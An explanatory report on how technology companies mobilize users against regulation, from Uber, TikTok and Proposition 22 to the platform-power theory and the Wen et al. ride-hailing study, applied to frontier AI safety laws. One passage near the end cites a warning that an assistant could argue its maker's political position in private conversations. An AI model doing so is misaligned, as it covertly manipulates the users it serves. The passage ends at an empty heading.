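# When technology firms mobilize users against AI safety rules

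## How a company turns its users into lobbyists

User mobilization is when a company asks its users to press lawmakers or voters for a policy it wants. Americans know it mostly from Uber, Airbnb and TikTok. Uber and Airbnb spent much of the 2010s fighting city and state rules with messages to their riders, drivers and hosts, and in March 2024 TikTok prompted its users to call Congress about a bill aimed at the app. Governments have since begun to pass safety laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models, some of which also have very large user bases. Whether these companies could mobilize their users in the same way depends a good deal on how the practice works.

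### Four kinds of pressure

A company can try to influence a law through direct lobbying, in which its own representatives make its case to officials without involving the public. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025), a study of how American states came to regulate ride-hailing, cites a count of 370 active Uber lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

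When a company mobilizes its users, it has less control over the message than when it sends lobbyists, but the message comes from people who vote. In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on the growth of for-hire cars, and Uber put a link to a petition against the cap inside its app. The mayor and the City Council received 17,000 emails opposing the cap, according to an op-ed from that summer by the sociologist Edward Walker, who also co-wrote the ride-hailing study.

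Corporate grassroots lobbying is the wider practice of a company recruiting, training and funding members of the public to campaign on its behalf. These people need not be customers. Walker cites the cable company Comcast, which enlisted the beneficiaries of its philanthropy to support its merger with Time Warner.

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as spontaneous public support while hiding who organized or paid for it, or inventing the supporters. Walker notes that the beverage industry hired protesters to oppose soda taxes, and a hired protester who passes for an ordinary citizen fits this definition. Walker uses the word more loosely, for any participation that looks grassroots but was orchestrated by a wealthy patron, and argues that campaigns like Uber's blur the line between astroturfing and grassroots support. But Uber ran its New York campaign inside its own app and under its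 own name, so officials almost certainly knew who had prompted the emails. People who join a campaign that a company openly orchestrates can still mean what they write.

### A campaign, step by step

TikTok's March 2024 campaign shows most of the steps. The company was fighting a bill that gave it six months to separate from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, or be removed from American app stores.

The company first decides which users to ask. Location matters most, because lawmakers answer to the people who can vote for them. TikTok wanted to sway Congress, so it needed users in the United States. Ride-hailing companies wanted state laws that would override hostile city rules, so they ran petitions state by state. A company with enough data can select users more precisely. While Portland, Oregon, was still keeping Uber's cars out, Uber registered as a delivery service and gave away ice cream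 there. It then used the delivery records to find the recipients and recruit them as lobbyists.

On the morning of Thursday 7 March, some TikTok users saw a push notification that read "Take action: Speak up against a TikTok shutdown", CBS News reported, and the next day a new page warned them that their "freedom to create" was at risk. Some users said they could not get past the first message without calling or restarting the app. TikTok said an X button or a swipe would close it, according to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*.

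In New York, Uber let riders select a "de Blasio" option that removed the available cars from the map and, in an example CBS News published, raised the estimated wait from 3 minutes to 25. In a caption, Uber told them this was what its service would look like if the mayor's bill passed.

Both companies presented a rule as a loss that users could picture, and both exaggerated the rule to do it. The New York bill limited new licences to 1 percent growth, about 200 cars, for a year while the city studied traffic. It would not have taken existing cars off the road. The 25-minute wait makes sense only in comparison with Uber's plan to add 10,000 drivers that year. As for TikTok, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a congressional panel on competition with China, called the word "shutdown" deceptive because a sale would have kept the app available. In the same letter, the committee conceded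 that without a sale the app would leave the stores. Whether "shutdown" was false or merely slanted therefore depends on how realistic a sale was.

Next the company supplies the words. TikTok gave callers a short script asking their representative to vote no, and Uber offered a petition. Some campaigns let users edit the text before sending it, and others don't.

The software then routes each message to the right office. In a second letter, which asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate TikTok, the House Select Committee on the CCP said that users who pressed "call now" had to enter a zip code, which TikTok used to direct the call to a particular member of Congress. The committee was hostile to TikTok, but its account of the mechanics matches the press reports. Without this routing, many people would never call, because they would have to find out who represents them and look up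 the number.

Finally, the company counts the responses. Because they pass through its own software, it can know within hours how many people responded and in which districts, and its direct lobbyists can cite the total in meetings as a sign of what constituents want. It is hard to know how often they do this, because those meetings are mostly private. Disclosure rules don't help much either. Wen and colleagues point out that lobbying laws in the United States and many other countries focus on direct lobbying and have weak provisions, or none, for companies that lobby through the public.

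### The rest of the toolkit

Most companies do more than message their users. Uber offered New Yorkers free rides to a rally at City Hall in June 2015, and also used television advertisements, robocalls and celebrity endorsements. Some companies pay organizers to recruit users, as Airbnb did with its hosts.

Other companies bypass the legislature with a ballot measure and ask users for votes instead of phone calls. Uber called on its users during the campaign for California's Proposition 22, which let companies treat gig workers as independent contractors and avoid paying benefits that state law would otherwise have required. Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists* describes riders in this and other campaigns as unpaid lobbyists.

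The most direct tactic is to withdraw a service, or threaten to, so that users feel the effects of a rule. Ride-hailing companies left some cities after local governments announced new regulations. A company that withdraws may not need to send users a message, since anyone who opens the app and finds no cars already has a grievance. But the company also loses revenue, and users may blame it for leaving.

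### What apps changed

Companies were recruiting the public long before smartphones. Wen and colleagues mention early American banks that got their depositors to endorse the illegal currencies the banks issued during financial crises, and makers of dietary supplements who mobilized consumers against their regulators. According to *The formation of a grassroots industry* (Walker, 2014), the industry of consultants who organize such campaigns for a fee developed largely in the 1970s and 1980s.

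By 2010 a large share of big companies had hired grassroots consultants. In research for the book *Grassroots for Hire*, Walker estimates that about 40% of Fortune 500 firms have done so. Walker searched the consultants' client lists for the 444 publicly traded companies in the 2007 Fortune 500 and found 174 of them, or 39%. Walmart, IBM, AT&T and Pfizer were among the most frequent names. The lists don't show whom the consultants recruited, and they leave out companies that ran their campaigns in-house.

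Apps first lowered the cost of reaching each person. Matt Stempeck, an engineer who tracked these campaigns, told Splinter that an advertiser could not buy a feature on the Uber app at any price, because the space is too valuable, while Uber could add one whenever it liked. Apps also made it easier for users to act. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a law article about companies whose business plan depends on changing the law, Pollman and Barry (2017) list mobilizing users among the standard tactics. In a summary of the argument, they write that such a company can make civic engagement easier for its users, and they cite Uber's in-app petitions as an example.

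Targeting also improved. A platform has an account for each user, often with a location and a record of behaviour, so it can pick out the users likely to agree with it, whereas a soap manufacturer mostly doesn't know who buys its soap.

The third change is speed. TikTok's notification went out on a Thursday morning, and calls flooded congressional offices the same day. Uber's message reached people as they were trying to get a car, probably when they cared most about how many cars were available.

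Even so, companies seldom ask their users to lobby for them. Platformer called the tactic "rare but not unprecedented" and named Uber, Facebook, Google and Netflix as companies that had put calls to action inside their apps. Wen and colleagues studied all fifty states from 2012 to 2019 and found state-level petition drives by ride-hailing companies in about one in ten of the 400 state-years, all of them by Uber.

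### What frontier safety laws require

A frontier safety law puts testing, reporting, security or liability duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act,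 which takes effect in January 2027, has the same thresholds but a 72-hour deadline, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations and requires providers of models above it to notify the European Commission and to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those providers up to 3% of global turnover, or have them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. All of these duties fall on developers rather than on the people who use their models.

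That makes it hard to campaign against these laws the way Uber did against a cap on cars. A cap means longer waits, which Uber could show users on a map. A company that has to publish a risk framework or report an incident within 72 hours has nothing comparable to show, because its chatbot works the same as before. The exception is the European power to have a model withdrawn, which users would notice at once.

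### Whom an AI company could call on

AI companies have several kinds of users, each with different things to lose. Consumers, who use a chatbot or an image generator for themselves, are the most numerous and the easiest to reach through an app. They care mainly about whether the product stays available, what it costs and how well it works.

Business customers buy access to a model for their staff or build their own products on it. They are far fewer than individual users, but suddenly losing access could stop their work, and many already have lawyers and trade associations to speak for them. Their interests do not always match the developer's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for companies that build on another company's model to report the provider for breaking the rules.

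Software developers write programs with AI models or modify the models themselves. Many belong to the open-source community, a loose group of developers, researchers, small firms and hosting sites that build and share openly available software and models. They stand to lose access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to consider the open-source community's input when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier developer.

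### Three views of the practice

Observers have drawn three conclusions from these campaigns. The first is that loyal users protect a platform from regulation because lawmakers fear angering the many people who depend on it. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call this influence platform power. The second is that mobilized users can win a company the law it wants but also bring stricter rules. This conclusion rests mainly on the ride-hailing study by Wen and colleagues. The third is that users are speaking for themselves and the company has only made it easier for them to be heard.

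Evidence can at least narrow the questions that divide these views. One is whether mass messages influence lawmakers, and whether they still do when some of the senders are fake. Another is whether people who use AI want weaker safety rules in the way that riders wanted Uber to be legal, and how they react when a model they rely on disappears. A third is what open-source developers have won by fighting safety bills. Frontier developers are a more unusual case because some of them have backed the laws that bind them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear what such a company would ask its users to say.

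## The view that loyal users protect a platform from regulation

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, trace platform power to a company's users rather than its money. In their account, politicians leave a popular service alone before any campaign starts, so its users don't have to write to anyone.

### How platform power differs from lobbying and investment

Political scientists usually distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power covers companies' deliberate efforts to influence policy, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns and supplying lawmakers with information. Structural power comes from companies' ability to invest elsewhere. Politicians know this and avoid policies that might lead to job losses, even if no company has asked them to.

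Technology companies have plenty of instrumental power. Internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009, and Amazon's spending rose from $2.5 million to roughly $13 million in five years. But Culpepper and Thelen doubt that this power is the main source of the companies' influence, because they think most politicians favor the companies even before being lobbied.

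Platform power is closer to structural power, since both work mostly through politicians' fears, but the loss they fear is different. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and no one expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new regulation. A politician who regulates them worries instead about voters who have lost a free search engine or a cheap ride.

A company needs many users, though not a monopoly, for their loyalty to protect it from regulation. Culpepper and Thelen argue that platform power also requires users who both depend on the company and feel affection for it, as with Amazon or Google, and a direct connection to those users through their phones. Households depend on their electricity company, but few love it, and they want the state to keep it in check because it could overcharge them. People love Lego, but they could manage without it.

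Once enough people rely on a service every day, politicians avoid even considering rules that would take it away. This kind of influence keeps an issue off the agenda rather than winning a fight over it, and political scientists call it the second face of power. This claim is the boldest part of the argument and the hardest to check. A bill that nobody introduced leaves no record, and politicians may also have stayed quiet because they saw nothing wrong.

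Researchers normally look for business power in cases where companies defeat the public or the government. Culpepper and Thelen write that the big platforms mostly lack power by this standard, because the public tends to want the same thing as the company, at least in the short run. They cite polls from 2018 to show that people thought well of these firms. Platform companies took five of the top six places in YouGov's global brand ranking, and 74% of respondents to the Edelman Trust Barometer trusted technology businesses to do what is right, compared with 62% for the next sector listed. In a Pew survey of American adults, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do it.

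These polls show goodwill, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would vote against a politician who regulated Amazon. Culpepper and Thelen also concede that consumers have no obvious reason to oppose a rule that leaves a service just as convenient, but they still expect some resistance, partly because people who say they value privacy often give it up for a slightly lower price.

### When users stop protecting the company

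Culpepper and Thelen compare users' support to the "permissive consensus" on European integration. For decades most voters mildly favoured integration and let their leaders pursue it, until it began to affect taxes, spending and the currency. Support for a platform is similarly broad and shallow, and two kinds of event can end it.

Users may stop protecting a platform when an event sets them against the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the servers of Google, Facebook and others. The European Parliament was then drafting its privacy regulation, the GDPR, and hardly anyone outside the industry was paying attention. The revelations linked the companies to the spying, and the outrage helped to strengthen the law. Five years later, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data.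 In a poll of Americans soon afterwards, 56% named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, and Google came next with 5%. California then passed a broad online privacy law within a week of its drafting.

Not every scandal has this effect. Culpepper and Thelen think Amazon's customers are unlikely to organize against the harsh working conditions its fast delivery depends on, because they benefit from those conditions.

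A company is also in danger when an issue leads people to think as citizens rather than as consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies argued that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded taxes. Denmark's largest union, 3F, worried about funding for the welfare state and paid for comic videos in which a man called Poul Uberman praises Uber until colleagues and relatives point out what it costs public services. The videos got over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017 after parliament tightened the taxi law. A Japanese study that Culpepper and Thelen cite gives some experimental support for the psychology, as prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%.

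Supporters of the theory can use these exceptions to explain almost any defeat afterwards. They can credit a platform's users when it wins and claim, when it loses, that someone must have got people thinking as citizens. To test the theory, they have to use it to predict who will win.

The view does make a few predictions of this kind. It predicts that companies will do better when their users can vote for the officials who decide. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities that regulate it, while Airbnb's guests mostly live elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen note that mayors in several countries have been tougher on Airbnb. The view also predicts that companies will do worse before courts and independent regulators. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India and urged people to send supportive comments to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained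 that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the company.

A summary from the Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper works, says that he and his coauthor have data showing that parliaments challenge platforms less often than other regulators do. The article itself presents this only as an expectation, illustrates it with a handful of cases, and says that platform power is too recent to test systematically.

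### New York, 2015 and 2018

New York is a useful test because the city tried to cap Uber's growth twice under the same mayor. Uber fought the first attempt, in 2015, through its app.

According to an Associated Press account in Insurance Journal's *Despite Truce, Uber Agreement Keeps Tensions High at NYC City Hall* (2015), Council speaker Melissa Mark-Viverito called Mayor de Blasio on 21 July, while he was at a conference at the Vatican. She told him she had enough votes to pass the cap but was losing support and wanted another option. Within hours, Uber's policy director for New York emailed the deputy mayor to offer talks. The two sides reached a deal the next day, a day before the Council was due to vote.

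The city agreed to set aside the cap for four months while it studied traffic. In return, Uber promised to share ride data, work towards making its cars more accessible and contribute money to public transport. Yellow-taxi drivers jeered Mayor de Blasio at City Hall for giving in. The study, published in January 2016, did not attribute the rise in congestion to the apps, and de Blasio dropped the cap.

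The Council shelved the bill while support was slipping, but it is unclear how much Uber's users contributed to that outcome. Uber also spent $3 million on advertisements accusing the mayor of being beholden to the yellow-taxi industry. One tabloid credited Governor Andrew Cuomo and the model Kate Upton, who had tweeted in support of Uber.

Most New York voters shared Uber's view of the dispute, whether or not they held it before the campaign. A Quinnipiac University poll, reported in Insurance Journal's *Poll* (2015), found that 65% believed taxi-industry donations were behind the efforts to limit Uber, and only 18% thought those efforts were in the city's best interest. Mayor de Blasio's disapproval rating rose from 40% in May to 44% in early August, but Fortune (2015) put his approval at 44% in both polls, so he seems to have lost little existing support over the fight. None of the polling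 separates people who saw the message in the app from those who saw the television advertisements.

New York also fits badly with the boldest part of the theory, that politicians hold back before anyone has spoken up. Fear of Uber's riders did not stop de Blasio from proposing a cap, and the speaker at one point had the votes to pass it. Politicians backed away only after a loud and expensive campaign, which may be evidence for user mobilization.

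Three years later the city tried again. By then about 80,000 vehicles were completing 17 million app-booked rides a month, according to Fleishman's *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (2018). On 8 August 2018 the Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for a year. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission told drivers in *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018) that existing licences would not be affected and that wheelchair-accessible cars were exempt. The same package set minimum pay for drivers. The large ride-hailing companies opposed it. In *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018), Reuters called the cap the first by any major American city.

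Uber had more users in 2018 than in 2015 but was less protected from regulation, so a larger user base does not by itself bring more protection. Culpepper and Thelen's point about citizens offers one explanation. The 2015 debate was largely about waiting times and taxi donations, whereas by 2018 drivers' incomes had fallen and several drivers had killed themselves. In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio, City Council, Advocates Celebrate Passage of For-Hire Vehicles Legislation* (2018), de Blasio talked about "putting hardworking New Yorkers ahead of corporations" and did not mention riders.

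Another, more mundane explanation is that riders had less to lose in 2018. A cap in 2015 would have held back a service that was still growing into unserved parts of the city, while the 2018 cap froze a fleet that was already very large. The theory that users defend convenience can also account for this, but only if the result depends on how much a particular rule would hurt users as well as how many there are.

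Uber also stayed in New York. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) compares the company's record in New York, Madrid and Berlin and finds that platforms often adapt to local rules while continuing to contest them, which Valdez calls "contentious compliance". This finding helps correct accounts in which a platform either defeats the government or is driven out.

### Proposition 22 in California

Uber and Lyft appealed to California's voters after losing in the legislature. In 2019 the state passed AB 5, which made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber and Lyft had millions of riders in California, but the legislature passed the law anyway. In August 2020 a judge ordered both companies to treat their drivers as employees. They threatened to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold the day before the shutdown was due to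 begin.

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies wrote Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that would keep drivers as contractors and give them some smaller benefits, including guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on trips. The companies put in about $200 million, then a record for a ballot measure in the state. Their opponents, mostly labour unions, spent around $20 million.

The companies also campaigned through their apps. Uber showed riders a message warning of higher prices and longer waits if the measure failed, and riders had to tap a button before they could book. Drivers saw a screen that let them answer "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK". A group of drivers sued in October, arguing that Uber was pressuring its workforce, but a judge declined to stop the messages before the election. Uber again said it might leave. Shortly before the vote, Thelen told the politics site Good Authority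 that the campaign was a case of platform power, in which companies bypass existing laws by appealing directly to the public.

Nearly 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020. The Service Employees International Union and several drivers challenged it, and in August 2021 a trial judge ruled it unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and in July 2024 the California Supreme Court upheld the measure.

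The result alone doesn't show how much of it was due to users. Californians saw the television advertisements whether or not they used the apps, and riders saw both the advertisements and the in-app messages. A message in Uber's own app costs the company almost nothing, so the spending totals don't show how heavily it relied on those messages either. The obvious test would be to compare riders who saw the messages with similar riders who didn't, but only the companies have the records to do it.

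The vote does show that most California voters sided with the companies when asked to choose between the existing service and employment rights for drivers, which is roughly what Culpepper and Thelen would expect. But many people think the companies' tenfold spending advantage is enough to explain the result, and it would be hard to prove them wrong from this case. The passage of AB 5 is also hard for the theory to explain, since state lawmakers had plenty of warning that riders liked Uber and regulated it anyway.

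Thelen gives less weight to the apps themselves in explaining why such campaigns do well in the United States. American regulation is divided among many jurisdictions, unions are weak, investors will fund years of losses and legal fights, and competition law favours low prices over other goals. In other rich democracies, consumers are more often union members and less willing to side with a company against its workers. If this is right, a campaign that succeeded in California might not succeed in Europe.

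### Austin, 2016

Four years before Proposition 22, Uber and Lyft tried a ballot measure in Austin, Texas, and lost. The city council had voted in December 2015 to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. The companies said their own background checks were good enough and fingerprinting would make recruiting drivers too slow. They paid for a petition that forced a public vote on replacing the city's rules with ones they preferred.

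Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the city election campaign, many times what their opponents had. They advertised heavily and contacted riders directly, and one recipient sued Uber over its automated text messages. The companies said they would leave the city if they lost. On 7 May 2016, about 56% of voters rejected the measure.

Spending alone can't explain these results, because the companies outspent their opponents by a wider margin in Austin, where they lost, than in California. The number of riders can't fully explain them either, because Uber and Lyft were popular in Austin, a young city with a large technology industry. Turnout was under 20%, and many regular riders probably didn't vote. The question had also probably changed by election day, from whether people wanted Uber to whether two companies should be able to write the city's safety rules. That shift fits Culpepper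 and Thelen's distinction between consumers and citizens well, although nobody measured it.

Both companies switched off their apps in Austin two days after the vote. Riders could blame the council for the loss, but the council did not give in. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting moved in within weeks, along with a new local nonprofit, RideAustin, so riders annoyed at losing Uber had alternatives.

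In May 2017 the Texas legislature gave Uber and Lyft the law they wanted, overriding local ride-hailing rules that included Austin's fingerprint requirement. The companies returned to Austin as soon as the governor had signed the bill. Their withdrawal had given their lobbyists a vivid example, but most of the legislators who voted for the bill did not represent Austin, and the city's own voters had sided against the companies.

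*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) examines Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts. It describes how Uber first succeeded in ignoring the existing taxi rules and then obtained a separate set of rules for itself. The paper treats the main conflict as one between a challenger and the established taxi industry. On that reading, users were one of Uber's resources, and its readiness to start operating before settling the rules may have mattered just as much. Once a service is running, politicians who want to stop it have to take something away from people, which is harder than refusing permission for something people have never tried.

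### What the theory predicts for AI assistants

AI assistants are also already in use, and they clearly have the scale this view requires. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had recently used an assistant. Zou, who works at the company Profound, found that 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month, 77% had used Google's Gemini, and 58% used ChatGPT as their main assistant.

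Many of these people appear to rely on assistants in their daily lives. In finance, health care, information and professional services, at least 80% of the users in Zou's survey used AI for work. Roughly a third of users in most age groups used it for companionship. But the survey did not measure how well users would cope without assistants.

Lock-in looks weaker for AI assistants. The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini imply that at least 63% of users had used both within a month. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% preferred different assistants for different tasks. If one company withdrew its product to protest against a law, most of its customers would know of another assistant to use, just as riders in Austin soon found other ride services.

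This could change as assistants store more about their users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that years of personal history will make leaving an assistant harder, psychologically as well as practically, because a new one would know nothing about the user. The paper offers this as a proposition to be tested, and adds that rules letting people take their history to a competitor would weaken the effect.

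Lock-in also matters less if a law affects every assistant at once. People who have a problem with ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, but switching would not help if a rule made all the leading assistants slower or more expensive. Users might well blame the lawmakers, and the companies would have a common interest in encouraging them to.

Users can be devoted to a particular model without being loyal to the company that makes it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user for whom an update "felt like an unwanted breakup". It gives OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu in August 2025 as a large-scale example of such a loss. This attachment is stronger than anything most people feel about Amazon, but it turned users against OpenAI because OpenAI had taken the model away. Another user in the study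 built a replacement for a companion platform rather than wait for access to return.

An AI company can appeal to users directly through a message in its app, as Uber did, and it may eventually have a more powerful option, since its product talks to people all day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that companies could use their own systems to build public support for continued development. An assistant that argued for its maker's position in private conversations would be much harder to spot than a pop-up, but if the company's critics found out, they would have a strong argument against it.

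Privacy is probably where AI companies are most exposed to the kind of scandal that hurt Facebook. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, and roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on them. When choosing between hypothetical plans, respondents were willing to pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, nearly four times what they would pay to avoid training. A leak that showed employees reading intimate chats could quickly set users against a company. General goodwill is already limited, with only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users saying they trusted AI broadly.

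The theory therefore predicts that users will protect AI companies from frontier safety laws much less than their numbers would suggest. Most of these laws leave the assistant unchanged, so users have little to defend. The laws aim to prevent disasters, a purpose people are more likely to judge as citizens than as users. The theory predicts that politicians would hesitate far more over a rule that removed a popular assistant or sharply raised its price. This prediction is about how politicians will behave and doesn't depend on what AI users tell pollsters about safety rules.

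Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test Culpepper and Thelen's theory on AI companies, and the nearest ones start from other ideas. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as an event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. They use political scientist John Kingdon's framework, in which policy changes when a problem, a solution and favourable politics come together. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), the same researchers call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can play so many roles in policymaking at once. Both articles study what the companies do, not whether lawmakers have dropped or softened an AI bill because they feared how chatbot users would react. Answering that question would probably require interviews with the lawmakers.

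Culpepper and Thelen expect regulators who don't face elections to be the most serious threat to platforms, and the European Commission may be the clearest case. If the Commission used its power to have a model withdrawn, the model's users could not vote the Commission out.

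## The view that mobilized users bring stricter rules

Culpepper and Thelen expect a company's users to protect it from regulation. Wen and colleagues found that states where Uber ran a petition drive among its riders legalized ride-hailing sooner than similar states, but also imposed stricter safety rules on it.

Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber and its riders both wanted ride-hailing to be legal but disagreed about how strictly to protect riders. Riders wanted insured cars and properly vetted drivers, while Uber opposed strict insurance and vetting rules because they raised its costs and slowed its recruiting. In a 2016 survey, 76% of ride-hailing users considered insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates essential to public safety. A lawmaker who hears from thousands of riders can therefore please them by both legalizing the service and regulating it.

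Other companies have had similar problems. Airbnb's hosts helped it defend its right to operate, but some of them also pushed for protections for hosts and visitors beyond what Airbnb wanted. In 2019 Amazon had a group of warehouse workers publicly defend its working conditions, and other employees joined in to criticize those conditions. If the pattern holds for AI, a company would be safer asking users to defend their access to a chatbot than to oppose safety testing.

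### Measuring campaigns and rules

For each of their 400 state-years, Wen and colleagues recorded whether Uber had asked its users to sign an online petition to the state government. They left out petitions to city governments and treated ride-hailing as legal from the year a state passed its first law allowing it.

They then scored how strict each state's rules were. They looked for requirements that taxi companies demanded and ride-hailing companies opposed, and found four:

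- insurance above the level that ride-hailing companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- a commercial licence on top of an ordinary driving licence
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

Wen and colleagues gave a state one point for each of the four rules it imposed. They scored only states that had already legalized ride-hailing, which left 220 state-years. Most scores were low. Of the 49 states that had legalized it by 2019, 14 required the inspection, 10 the extra licence, 10 the higher insurance and 5 the fingerprints, an average of 0.8 rules per state.

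For comparison, they measured direct lobbying as the percentage of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for ride-hailing companies. The average was 0.72%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much states differed) of 0.76 percentage points.

Uber chose where to campaign, and it may have chosen states where it expected trouble, which might have passed strict rules anyway. To correct for this, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrument, meaning something that made an Uber campaign more likely but had no other connection to ride-hailing law. Airbnb and Uber grew over the same years, faced government bans from 2013 and concentrated on the same large cities, so hosts tended to protest in the places where Uber campaigned. But Airbnb was fighting different bills in different legislative committees, so a protest by its hosts should not have changed the rules for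 Uber.

To make this correction, Wen and colleagues first used the host protests, along with state characteristics such as population, income and party control, to predict how likely Uber was to campaign in each state and year. The gap between that prediction and what Uber did reflects reasons for campaigning that the data don't show. They then controlled for this gap when estimating the effect of a campaign on legalization and strictness. They also controlled for taxi protests, taxi lobbyists, local bans and the number of neighbouring states that had already legalized.

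### What Uber gained and what it cost

States with a campaign legalized ride-hailing at about 4.7 times the rate of similar states without one. This main result for legalization comes from a coefficient of 1.555 on a logarithmic scale (e^1.555 ≈ 4.7). The difference is in how quickly states legalized, since nearly all of them eventually did.

The coefficient for strictness is 0.563, and e^0.563 is about 1.76, so a campaign was associated with a score about 75% higher. Because scores were low to begin with, that amounts to only about three extra rules for every five states. A state that would otherwise have had the average 0.8 of the four rules would have had about 1.4.

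By contrast, a standard deviation more direct lobbying went with a legalization rate about 45% higher and rules about 20% less strict. The coefficients are for one percentage point of a state's lobbyists, and a standard deviation is 0.76 points, so the multipliers are e^(0.489 × 0.76) ≈ 1.45 for legalization and e^(−0.294 × 0.76) ≈ 0.80 for strictness.

These figures don't show that Uber should have stuck to lobbyists. The two effects on legalization aren't directly comparable, because one is the effect of having a campaign at all and the other is the effect of a fairly modest change in lobbying, one standard deviation. Uber also needed to be legal far more than it needed to avoid a vehicle inspection. If the estimates are right, its petitions made legalization much faster and added, on average, less than one rule per state, a trade many companies would accept.

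Wen and colleagues also tested the four rules one at a time. Campaigns were associated with a higher chance of each rule, but the evidence is weaker for insurance and fingerprinting. Each of those two estimates is less than twice its standard error, which is short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tests also include the years before a state had legalized ride-hailing, so a campaign that sped up legalization could appear to have produced the rules that came with it.

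### Why a petition might lead to stricter rules

One of four explanations Wen and colleagues considered is that a petition reminds lawmakers that voters are watching, which should matter most where elections are close. They measured competition by how evenly the two parties split the seats in the legislature. Where the split was closer, campaigns had a larger effect on both legalization and strictness, although the result for strictness is borderline. Competition made no difference to the effect of lobbying.

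News coverage may also have contributed. A large petition drive attracts reporters, and some will write about assaults and crashes as well as waiting times. Wen and colleagues counted each state's news reports that mentioned Uber or Lyft along with words such as "assault" or "collision". In states with more of these reports the year before, campaigns did less to speed up legalization and more to make the rules stricter.

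The strict rules might instead have been a concession. A company that resorts to mobilizing its users may be in a weak position and might accept fingerprinting in return for a law that lets it operate. Wen and colleagues doubt this, because campaigns were also associated with stricter rules passed after legalization, when Uber no longer had to bargain for its legal status. But in the same test, more lobbying was also associated with stricter later rules, the opposite of their overall finding on lobbying. This test is probably too fragile to rule out a bargain.

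One possible explanation is that users departed from the script. Uber's template for a 2016 petition in Florida complained about the amount of insurance the state might require, but a rider who could edit the text might have deleted that part or asked for safer cars. Users could edit their messages in 54% of the campaigns. States with those campaigns had strictness scores about twice as high as states without a campaign, whereas campaigns with fixed messages had no clear effect on strictness. Both kinds of campaign sped up legalization.

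This fits the idea that riders expressed their own views, but Wen and colleagues never saw the messages and call the evidence suggestive. The two estimates are also imprecise enough that the gap between them could be due to chance. No one has shown that riders wrote to their legislators asking for fingerprint checks.

The number of signatures made no detectable difference, so lawmakers may have responded more to the existence of a campaign than to its size. But the signature data are poor. Uber had closed its petition sites, so Wen and colleagues relied on archived copies, which may predate the final count, and on news reports with round figures such as "more than 10,000". Errors like these could easily hide a real effect.

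### Doubts about cause and effect

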